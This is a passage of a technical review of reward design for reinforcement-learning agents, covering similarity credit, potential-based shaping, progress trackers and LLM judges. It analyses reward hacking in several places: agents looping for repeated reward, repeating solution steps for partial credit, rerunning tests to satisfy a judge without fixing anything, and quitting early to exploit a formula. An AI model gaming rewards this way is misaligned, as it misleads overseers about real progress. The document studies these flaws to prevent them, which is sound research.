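Xu and colleagues examined 2,555 steps from early in training to see what SCPO credits. Of the credited failed steps, 74% had the same command and reply as a step in a successful attempt. The remaining credited steps were also closer to successful ones than uncredited steps were. Xu and colleagues measured this closeness with a different model from the one that assigns the credit, so the result isn't circular.

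Identical text can still come from different situations. For example, going to the microwave may produce the same reply whether or not the agent is holding the apple. The analysis also compares each credited step with the nearest successful step, which may not be the reference step it earned credit for.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a credited step may be irrelevant or harmful in its context. They argue that progress in ALFWorld and WebShop appears as coarse changes, such as a new location or page, which a general-purpose model can recognise. They add that crediting each position once limits the damage from a wrong match but doesn't guarantee a better policy. SCPO is not a form of potential-based shaping, which would provably leave the best policy unchanged.

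### When every attempt fails

SCPO has no reference if all eight attempts fail, so it leaves the group unchanged. This is a serious limitation when success is rare, because every attempt then fails in most groups. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest storing past successes to use as references. An expert demonstration might also work, but they tested neither.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, propose a way to learn from these groups without any reference. Their method, CovGPO, scores a failed attempt by

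P = (D − 1) / T,

where D is the number of different observations in the attempt and T is its number of steps. A repeated observation adds nothing to D, so this also rewards each discovery only once. A learner that spends fifty steps walking between the fridge and the counter sees three different observations, including the one at the start, and scores 0.04.

But a learner can see more of the kitchen without making progress on the task. One that tours twenty cupboards during its fifty steps scores 0.40, far more than one that heats the apple and then wanders between two places. Yang and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to success by resuming 246 pairs of failed attempts for another 25 steps. The attempts with higher coverage later succeeded 4.5% of the time and the others 3.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore treat coverage as a guide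 to exploration and use it only when every attempt in the group has failed.

Adding CovGPO, which uses no reference, to GiGPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. These gains are only slightly smaller than SCPO's, and the success rate on Pick2 is the same, at 90.9%. Rewarding similarity to a successful attempt is therefore not the only way to get such an improvement.

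Yang and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the coverage scores with random numbers. Success on ALFWorld fell to 83.6%, below GiGPO's result, so giving failed attempts different scores was not enough on its own. Xu and colleagues report no such test with random credit, which would help show how much of SCPO's gain depends on matching the right steps.

### Mathematics and code

In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues applied the same method to mathematics and programming problems and saw no clear improvement. They attribute this to the pair-scoring model, which has not been trained to distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly wrong one. String matching has the same weakness. They suggest training the scoring model on examples from the subject, or replacing it with a program that verifies each step.

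Another possible cause is that SCPO's credit affects training only through GiGPO's comparison of steps taken from the same state. Agents in a kitchen often return to the same state, but two written solutions rarely contain the same text up to a given point. Feng and colleagues note that GiGPO becomes plain GRPO when no states recur. If the experiments kept this part of the method, most of the credit would have cancelled out, and even a perfect pair-scoring model would have made little difference.

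## Rewarding the change in similarity instead of its level

The trainer could reward the learner for becoming more similar to the demonstration and penalize it for becoming less similar, instead of rewarding it for being similar. The learner then gets no net reward if its similarity changes and returns to its starting level, and the trainer doesn't need to record what the learner has already matched.

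The exact version of this idea is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Shaping means adding rewards to the task reward to guide the learner. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be its similarity to a demonstration. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward, where γ is the learner's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which policies are best.

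### The bicycle and the ball

Reward loops in earlier projects motivated the rule. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the work of Ng, Harada and Russell. Ng, Harada and Russell also described a soccer program that earned a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

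Klassen simplifies the bicycle example to a few positions in a row. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the trainer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If the trainer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential, the backward move loses an extra 3. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

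### Why the loop cancels

In the kitchen, suppose the counter has a potential of 0.2 and the fridge 0.8, and a learner at the counter starts walking back and forth between them. With γ = 0.95, the possible rules give these rewards:

| Reward | To the fridge | Back to the counter | One round trip, discounted | Endless round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of similarity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 10.2 |
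| Potential-based change | 0.56 | −0.61 | −0.0195 | −0.2 |
| Gains only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.7 |
| Change without γ | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| New maximum only | 0.6, once | 0 | 0.6, once | 0.6 |

Rewarding the level of similarity gives the learner 1.0 per round trip before discounting. With potential-based shaping, the walk to the fridge gives 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.56 and the walk back gives 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.61. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by γ = 0.95, and the round trip is worth 0.56 − 0.95 × 0.61 = −0.0195. If the trainer drops the negative reward for walking back, as Randløv and Alstrøm did, every round trip gives 0.56 and the learner is again rewarded for looping. Leaving γ out of the shaping reward also makes the round trip's value slightly positive, because the learner discounts the loss more than the gain.

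The cancellation holds for any path. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All attempts from the same starting state therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking by task reward doesn't change. The earlier inequality between looping and finishing no longer includes similarity.

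Klassen gives the proof in terms of Q(s, a), the best expected return the learner can get after taking action a in state s. This value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same relation holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

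### Paying only for a new maximum

The trainer can also stop the loop by giving a reward only when similarity exceeds M, its highest value so far in the attempt. The reward is then max(0, Φ(s′) − M). The first walk to the fridge gets a reward of 0.6, and later walks get none. SCPO's credited frontier applies the same principle to positions in the reference.

However, the reward now depends on history. The same walk earns 0.6 or nothing depending on whether the learner has been to the fridge before, so a learner that observes only the current state can't predict the reward. The trainer can add M to the learner's observations, much as Aytar and colleagues gave their agents the distance to the next checkpoints.

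The learner can also become less similar to the demonstrations without a penalty. That helps a robot that has to pull out a jammed peg before trying again, but a robot that lifts an object and then drops it keeps the reward for lifting it. If the similarity score is noisy, wandering for longer gives the learner more chances to reach a new highest score by accident. The total reward is limited, but it differs between attempts, so this reward can change which policy is best.

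### The end of an episode

If the final state keeps its potential, the learner gains by ending in a state that resembles the demonstration. Suppose a learner can finish the task in 20 steps for a reward of 1, in a state with a potential of 1, or end the episode after two steps in a useless state with a potential of 0.9. At γ = 0.95, finishing is worth 0.74 (0.38 for the task plus 0.36 for the final potential), while giving up is worth 0.81. If the final potential is set to zero, the last step subtracts all the potential the learner has built up, and finishing is worth 0.38 more than giving up.

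Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit ends an episode. They add that the potential just before the goal should be smaller than the reward for reaching it. Otherwise the final step has a negative reward, and a learner that is still exploring may avoid the goal.

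Their experiments show that learning can fail in practice even though the guarantee holds, because the proof covers the best policy, which the learner may take a very long time to find. In one grid world, every move gave a reward of −1. To offset this penalty, they lowered every potential by about 20 except the final one, which stayed at zero. Ending an episode anywhere, even by reaching the time limit, then earned about 20. In some runs, the learner kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out, and didn't learn the task within the training budget.

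The learner's initial estimates matter for the same reason. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value of each state as its potential, which should be the best possible guide. A learner whose initial estimates were all zero converged quickly, but learners that started with estimates of −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

Small improvements can also earn a negative reward. If the potential is positive and rises by δ, then F is negative whenever

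δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.95, a learner at a potential of 0.80 must reach at least 0.843 to earn a positive reward. Moving to 0.84 earns −0.002. This is better than standing still, which earns −0.04, but a learner that expected zero will at first treat the move as a mistake. This problem is likely to occur with long demonstrations, where each step changes the similarity only slightly. If every step adds 0.01, each advance earns a negative reward once the potential passes 0.19.

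### Potentials that change during training

A trainer may want to improve the potential as the learner reaches new states. According to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. For the potentials to cancel in the sum, the trainer must subtract the same potential when the learner leaves a state that it added when the learner arrived. If the learner arrives at a potential of 0.8 and the trainer lowers it to 0.5 before the learner leaves, subtracting only 0.5 lets the learner keep the other 0.3.

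Even with the extended guarantee, learning with a changing potential isn't easy, because the learner's existing estimates reflect the old potential and may be too high or too low for the new one. Müller and Kudenko leave open how a learner can reuse those estimates efficiently.

### Demonstrations as potentials

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, turned similarity to a demonstration into a potential. For a state s and action a, they search the demonstrations for the closest state in which the demonstrator took the same action:

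Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

where s_d is a demonstrated state and σ sets how far its influence reaches. The potential is zero if no demonstration contains the action. With σ = 0.2, a state at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest match has a potential of 0.90, and one at a distance of 0.5 has 0.54. This is a nearest-state rule, which would reward loops if the trainer paid for its level.

On Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, learning was much faster with one demonstration of 128 steps than with the task reward alone. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, a method that first summarised the demonstrations with a decision tree did better. About 5% of the demonstrated moves were random, and the tree smoothed them out, while the potential favoured them like any other demonstrated move.

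Brys and colleagues also tested their learner on a version of Super Mario, with demonstrators whose average scores ranged from 962 to 2,619 points. The learner matched or beat the alternatives with every demonstrator. But in this game they used the potential only to set the learner's initial estimates, which worked better than also adding F to the reward.

When the potential depends on the action, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which changes with the learner's first action. Brys and colleagues cite a proof that shaping still preserves the ranking of policies, but Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, show that the best policy can change unless the learner adds the potential back when it chooses an action. Suppose the demonstrated action has a value of 1.0 and a potential of 0.9, while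 another action has a value of 0.9 and a potential of zero. After shaping, their values are 0.1 and 0.9, so the learner would avoid the demonstrated action even though it is better. Adding the potentials back restores the original values.

Wu and colleagues trained neural networks on demonstrations to supply the potentials, then tested them on inserting a peg into a hole. Learners with shaping found the best policy even though some demonstrations lifted the peg too high or pushed it away from the best path. When they instead added an imitation term to the training objective, giving it too much weight led to a worse policy. On a real robot arm, shaping produced a good policy after about 200 episodes, while the same algorithm without it never found the hole. Performance with shaping then dipped because the arm tried to take a straighter path and hit the holder more often.

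D-Shape (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only the demonstrated states. Its potential is the negative distance between the learner's state and the state that comes next in the demonstration at that time. The learner also observes this target state, so the potential depends only on what the learner can see. The targets follow the demonstration's timing, but a difference in pace can only slow learning and can't make matching that timing the goal.

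D-Shape found the shortest route on empty grids of up to 30 by 30 squares, where the learner received a penalty for each step until it reached the far corner. It did so even when the demonstration stopped as many as 12 squares from the goal. Adding the negative distance directly to the task reward also worked at a suitable weight, but too large a weight made the learner diverge from the best route. Tests with parts of the method removed showed that much of the gain in speed came from shaping, and most of the rest from relabelling past attempts as successful attempts to reach wherever they ended. These grids favour the method because distance along an optimal demonstration almost perfectly measures the remaining work.

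The same approach works with video. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) compared the knees and feet of a simulated runner with those of a person in a YouTube video. After 12 hours of training, their runner was twice as fast as one trained without the video. They then used a slow simulated runner as the demonstrator. After 12 hours, the learner was only as fast as one trained without a demonstration, so the poor demonstration had done little to help or harm it. After 20 hours, the learner ran more than twice as fast as its demonstrator.

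### Potentials from a vision-language model

A written description of the goal can replace a demonstration. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave pairs of images from the robot's attempts to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and the model chose the image that looked closer to the goal. They trained a network on these choices to give each image a score between 0 and 1, then multiplied the score by 0.9 to keep the potential below the goal reward of 1. As the network improved, they recalculated the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so that each stored step used a single version of the potential.

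They tested the method on four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in a simulated kitchen, with five training runs each. Agents learned faster with it than with the sparse task reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two. Adding the network's score directly to the reward worked about as well for opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. This comparison supports rewarding the change, because both methods used a vision-language model's judgements and also received the task reward.

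The model's judgements were often wrong. It judged 75% of image pairs correctly for the microwave task and 59% for the button task. For opening a drawer or a door, its accuracy was 48–49%, no better than always choosing the first image. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Learning the door task became clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were correct. But even with every label wrong, the learner eventually did better than with the sparse reward, after a slower start. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from more varied exploration rather than accurate labels.

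*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary added rewards on a humanoid robot. Shaping sped up learning only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

### Why shaping needs a task reward

With no task reward, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀). A learner that completes the demonstration, one that walks in circles and one that never moves all receive the same total, so training doesn't favor any of them. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that the incentive to end in the goal state must come from the original reward. Potential-based shaping can help a learner find a known goal sooner, but it can't define the goal, so a trainer who has only demonstrations needs something else to reward.

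The cancellation also means the rule has no effect in some language-model training. Suppose eight attempts start from the same state, and GRPO compares their total shaped rewards. Shaping lowers every total by the same Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change the advantages. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is still zero. GiGPO's extra comparison doesn't help, because it compares returns from the same state, and shaping lowers all of those by the same Φ(s).

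The learners in the robot and game experiments can benefit because they update their estimates after each step, using the immediate reward and their current estimate of later rewards, instead of waiting for the whole return. A rise in potential can therefore guide them long before they first reach the goal. Adding the potential to the initial estimates has the same effect in simple cases.

### Keeping the gain at the end

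If the trainer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the change in similarity can act as a reward in its own right. Without discounting, the rewards add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), the total improvement over the attempt. A loop still adds nothing to the total, and attempts that end in different places can now have different totals. But the learner now aims for a high final similarity, so the guarantee about the original task no longer applies.

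*Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward for a language model that answers questions about very long documents. The model reads one piece at a time and rewrites a short memory after each. Its reward for an update is the change in recall, here the share of the correct answer's words that the memory contains. If the answer has two words, adding one gives a reward of 0.5 and deleting it gives −0.5. The model therefore gains nothing by deleting and restoring the answer. As with any reward for recall, it can still gain by adding guesses, within the memory's length limit.

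Training compares each update only with updates at the same point in other attempts, so it can penalize an update for keeping a correct answer found earlier. Suppose one of eight attempts finds a one-word answer early, and the other seven find it at a later step. At that later step, the seven each earn 1, while the early one earns 0 because its memory already had the answer. Its advantage from the memory reward is therefore −0.875.

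Shi and colleagues also reward the model for looking up old memories that contain answer words missing from the current memory and text. Because this reward doesn't measure a change over time, it doesn't cancel. A model that leaves the answer out of its memory could look it up and collect the reward at every step. Shi and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their training gives the model little incentive to delete the answer, because a memory update gets no credit for rewards at later steps.

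They varied the weight on the correct final answer, and the step rewards together received the rest. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model for different numbers of documents.

| Weight on the final answer | 50 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| 0.8 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 |
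| 0.5 | 71.7 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| 0.2 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 49.6 | 52.0 |

A small weight on the step rewards raised scores by one to three points in most columns, and by 14 points with 400 documents. A weight of 0.8 lowered scores by more than 10 points with the longest inputs. True potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged at any weight, but these step rewards compete with the reward for the final answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewarding the change in recall from the effects of the lookup reward and a reward for correct formatting.

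In *Learning to Present* (2026), Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam apply the idea to a model that makes slide presentations. After each action, such as editing a slide, the step reward is

r = (Q_new − Q_old) + b,

where Q is a quality score between 0 and 1 that combines automatic checks with another model's judgement. The bonus b is 0.01 for an action that succeeds, −0.02 for one that fails and 0.1 for finishing the presentation.

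The paper describes this as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policy, but the formula doesn't meet the conditions for that. The quality changes add up to the final quality minus the initial quality, so they spread the task reward over the steps, which is reasonable if Q measures what the user wants. The bonuses, however, don't cancel when the model undoes an action. Moving a slide and moving it back leaves the quality unchanged and earns 0.02. Fifteen unnecessary actions earn 0.15, as much as raising the quality score by 0.15, and only the turn limit stops the model from collecting more.

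The trained seven-billion-parameter model reached 91.2% of the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, whose presentations had supplied its training examples, and improved on its starting point by 33.1%. These results provide little evidence about the step formula, because Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the GRPO updates as using the overall quality score of each output. A longer run of 1,000 steps ended in mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. The researchers attribute the collapse to the model drifting too far from its starting point.

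## Measuring task progress directly

Rewarding the change in similarity can still fail when a useless step resembles a useful one. A trainer that can observe the state of the task can measure progress directly, without comparing the learner's behavior to a demonstration. In the kitchen, it would check whether the learner is holding the apple, whether the apple is hot and whether it is on the table. Walking between the fridge and the counter changes none of these, even if each walk closely resembles the demonstration.

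A direct measure of task progress is hard to obtain. Researchers have written one by hand, had a language model write one as code, and asked a language model to judge each attempt.

### Subgoal trackers

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, used a tracker, a short program that reads each command and reply and updates a record of the task. For ALFWorld, the record includes the target object, its destination, what the agent is holding, the places it has checked and the current subgoal. The reward for each step is

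r = r_env + r_prog − r_err,

where r_env rewards success, r_prog rewards changes in the record that advance the task, and r_err covers errors, repetition and a small cost per step. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules, and the researchers checked them before training. The main amounts for ALFWorld are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | +3.0 |
| Advancing to the next subgoal | +1.0 |
| Placing the object correctly | +0.5 |
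| Invalid command | −0.3 |
| Repeated action without progress | −0.2 |
| Returning to a place already visited | −0.1 |
| Every step | −0.01 |

Under these rules, each return to the fridge or the counter lowers the reward by at least 0.11, so a learner that walks between them for a whole 30-step attempt loses about 3. Typing "heat apple" at the fridge lowers the reward by 0.31 each time. The learner's prompt also includes the record, which shows why the same walk earned a reward earlier and a penalty now.

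A tracker can still reward a loop if it lets the learner earn the reward for the same subgoal twice. Suppose the learner takes the apple, puts it back and takes it again. If the tracker returns to the earlier subgoal when the learner puts the apple back, the second pickup earns another 1.0, which is more than the learner is likely to lose in penalties. Xie and colleagues specify one-time bonuses only for SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. In ALFWorld, recording the furthest subgoal reached would prevent this, as would subtracting the full 1.0 when the learner moves backwards.

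The trained agents show no sign of such a loop. Supervised training on demonstrations gave Qwen3-8B a 61.7% success rate in unseen ALFWorld rooms, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.6%. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 76.8%.

Most of the WebShop gain did not depend on measuring progress. With a reward only at the end of the attempt, the model reached 72.2%, so the tracker's rewards and penalties added 4.6 points, or 23 of the 500 test goals. That difference is less than twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, and it comes from one training run with each reward scheme. Xie and colleagues also removed the progress rewards, the error penalties and the step cost one at a time, and the success rate fell each time. But the error penalties also cover mistakes such as choosing a wrong option or buying too early, so removing them doesn't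 isolate the effect of penalizing repetition.

Writing trackers takes work, so they also had GPT-5.4 write one for WebShop, including its reward rules. After supervised training, the model reached 61.2% with this tracker, almost as high as with the manual one. But reinforcement learning then raised it only to 65.8%, less than the model reached with the manual tracker and no progress rewards. Since the generated record was good enough for supervised training, the weakness is probably in the reward rules.

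### Penalties for repetition

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* provides the clearest test of a repetition penalty. Besides the comparison with GiGPO, the paper trains two ALFWorld agents from the same model with identical settings, except that only one is penalised for repeated, uninformative actions. The penalised agent repeated observations and revisited places far less often. It also found the target object more often and completed considerably more tasks, in both familiar and new rooms.

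A penalty that applies too readily also punishes useful repetition, such as going back to the fridge for a forgotten apple. *HIPIF* (2026), which trains agents through a series of subgoals, compares penalties in ALFWorld that begin at the first or the second repeat of the same action and observation. Performance fluctuated more late in training when the penalty began at the first repeat. A penalty of 0.1 worked best, while 0.2 helped early but caused fluctuations later, and 0.05 was slightly too weak.

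The trainer must also decide what counts as a repeat. A test for exact matches misses small variations, so *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, also penalises search queries that share most of their words with an earlier one. *VAGEN* (2025) describes agents that reuse sentences that a language-model judge once scored highly, even where those sentences no longer fit. Its penalty of 0.1 applies only if a response is both repetitive and wrong, so an agent can repeat a correct description without being penalised.

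Some penalties are too small to remove the incentive. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps of a solution to collect partial credit. The countermeasure subtracts 0.3 if a judge flags a loop and the answer is wrong, but the total reward can't fall below zero. A loop that gains 0.4 in partial credit still raises the total reward, and a model whose reward was already zero loses nothing by looping.

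Penalties, including small ones for each step, can also make giving up the better choice for a learner. In WebShop, the rules of Xie and colleagues deduct 0.25 for buying before choosing all the required options. Fifteen steps at 0.01 each deduct only 0.15, so the step penalty alone doesn't make buying the wrong product worthwhile. But a learner that keeps switching between two pages loses 0.11 per step, and with three or more steps left it would lose less by buying something at random. Ending the attempt stops the losses, just as it does when every reward is a negative distance.

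### Progress functions written by a language model

Robot tasks produce no text replies for a tracker to read, but a simulator can supply the positions of objects. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of these values and of the task. The model returned a list of subtasks, such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object", and two Python functions. One identifies the current subtask from the state s, and the other, Φ(s), calculates overall progress. The only language model that runs during training is a small encoder that turns the subtask's name into numbers for the learner.

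The reward is

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + b,

where s′ is the new state and b is a bonus if s′ meets the conditions for success. This is potential-based shaping, with measured progress as the potential, so moving towards an object and back again brings no net gain.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms in the Meta-World and ManiSkill benchmarks, with five training runs per task. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15% of the time. Replacing the generated reward with one written by experts lowered performance significantly.

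Another variant used Φ itself as the reward at every step, instead of the change in Φ. Success rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. The explanation is the same as for similarity. A robot that completes two of three equal subtasks and then waits still receives 0.67 at every step. Measuring progress correctly is therefore not enough if the reward is the level of progress rather than the change in it. The variant also seems to have lost the success bonus, which may explain some of the decline, but rising reward with falling success is what we would expect if the robot accumulates reward by waiting.

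The code may still be wrong, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues list language-model errors as a limitation. The guarantee for potential-based shaping limits the damage from a poor Φ, but it doesn't cover a wrong test for success.

### Counting subgoals with a judge

On a real phone, the trainer has neither a simulator nor short text replies, only screenshots. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. A language model judges each attempt from the goal, the agent's outputs and the screen at every step. The reward for the whole attempt is

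R = 0.5 × N_done/N_nec + 0.5 × N_nec/T,

where N_nec is the number of subgoals the judge considers necessary, N_done is how many of them the agent reached, and T is the number of steps. The first term measures progress, and the second, called quality, falls as the attempt gets longer. For a task with four subgoals, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Progress | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subgoals in eight steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
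| The same, plus eight useless retries | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| All four in eight steps | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All four in twelve steps | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two in four steps, then stops | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Stops after one step, none reached | 0.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The eight retries lower the reward by a quarter, so an agent gains nothing from empty repetition, but it can gain from stopping early. If each subgoal takes two steps, an agent that completes half the task and quits gets the same reward as one that completes all of it without a mistake, and more than one that completes it in twelve steps. An agent that stops after one step gets the most, because the published formula has no upper limit on quality. Capping quality at 1 would lower that attempt's reward to 0.5, below that of any completed attempt, but it wouldn't change the other rows.

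The judge also rates each step +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is useless but harmless, and −1 if it leads the task off course. Training subtracts the attempt's average rating from each step's rating and divides by the spread. If the judge rates the eight original steps +1 and the eight retries 0, each original step contributes +1 to the advantage and each retry contributes −1. These contributions always add up to zero within an attempt, so making the attempt longer can't increase their total. A low rating for quitting too soon would also discourage early stopping, though only on that one step.

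The agent completed 87.4% of the 150 requests in vivo's own benchmark, 5.1 percentage points more than the next-best model. On an easier benchmark, reinforcement learning with live devices raised the success rate from 74.9% to 82.0%, while reinforcement learning on stored attempts lowered it to 73.9%. No published experiment removes the progress term, the quality term or the step ratings, so how much each contributes is unknown.

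One experiment tested the judge's reliability. At first, the judge gave a single overall verdict, and an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions. The researchers replaced this with separate conditions that all had to hold, tied each one to a particular screen, and had the judge assess every attempt five times. With the same reward formula, success rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, a gain of about seven requests out of 150. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stricter conditions from that of the repeated judging, but it suggests that errors in judging can matter as much as the formula.

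### Progress compared with earlier attempts

Partial progress is most useful as a signal while the learner can't yet complete the task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, therefore reduced the reward for it as the learner improved. After each attempt, the agent's own language model reviews what happened and estimates the share of the task completed, φ. The extra reward is

R_int = max(0, φ − B),

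where B is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved.

If the best earlier group succeeded a quarter of the time, an attempt that fails with 60% of the task complete earns 0.35. Once a group has succeeded three quarters of the time, the same attempt earns nothing. The method is meant to reward improvement, but it compares an attempt's progress with past success rates rather than past progress. If no attempt has ever succeeded, B stays at zero, and the learner can earn 0.6 every round by repeating the same incomplete attempt.

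The printed formula can also inflate the return of longer episodes, because it gives R_int at every step and sums the discounted values. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.35 per step adds up to 1.6 over five steps and 3.8 over fifteen. Useless steps therefore raise the return as long as they don't lower the estimate of progress.

*RetroAgent* provides the clearest test of a judged progress term. On WebShop, with a seven-billion-parameter model and three training runs per condition, the results were:

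| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 ± 2.7 |
| The same, plus success above the earlier best | 75.0 ± 3.1 |
| The same, plus judged progress above the earlier best | 79.7 ± 3.1 |

The third row uses the same formula but replaces φ with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its result hardly differs from the second row's, so the gain of about five points seems to come from recognising partial progress. That gain is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not firm. The full method, which also stores written lessons from earlier attempts, reached 82.3% on WebShop and 95.6% on ALFWorld.

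*AgentPRM* (2025) supports measuring progress directly. It trains a reward model to predict both eventual success and how much each step improves the chance of success. Removing the progress prediction from training lowered the agent's performance under every sampling strategy in the experiment.

### When the judge can be misled

A judge can reward an agent for appearing to make progress when it hasn't made any. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains software agents with a judge, and one criterion calls for repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper adds exact checks for consecutive repeats and for commands that do nothing. These checks give either −1 or 0, so they can't increase the agent's reward.

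A judge's accuracy can also change as the learner improves. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model on 10,000 ALFWorld attempts to predict how well each action would turn out. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the predicted reward kept rising. Choudhury then trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too, so they did not reveal the drop in success.

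Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest attempts raised success on new games from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1% over three rounds. In *RetroAgent*, the accuracy of the agent's reviews fell steadily when the reviewing skill was not trained, but did not fall when the agent also trained on predicting success. Both remedies require knowing which attempts really succeeded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) still lists keeping judges reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

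### The case for keeping a reference

A similarity reward avoids much of this work because it needs only a reference and a way to compare the learner's behavior with it. Xie and colleagues had to define progress for each family of tasks, including nine in SciWorld. Generated progress functions also need the positions of objects, which a simulator provides but a video does not. With a similarity reward, Aytar and colleagues could use YouTube recordings for their Atari agents without access to the game's internal state. SCPO uses the learner's own successes as its reference. A demonstration can also show things that are hard to write down as subgoals, such as how a person runs.

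Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, uses demonstrations without any success signal. Its reward model learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. On ALFWorld, the agent came close to the expert's performance after one round of training. It did significantly better than with supervised training on demonstrations, and it needed fewer attempts than with the reward model that learned from success.

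None of these works compares a progress reward with a similarity reward with everything else held the same. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested against ELLM, an earlier method that originally rewarded an agent when its actions resembled a language model's plan, but their version for robots rewarded completed subtasks instead, so the result isn't evidence about similarity rewards. The published success rates on WebShop are close: 77.5% for SCPO, 76.8% for the manual tracker, and 79.7% for GRPO with discounted returns and judged progress. These figures don't establish which kind of reward is better, because the three differ in their training methods and the tracker results also come from a different base model.
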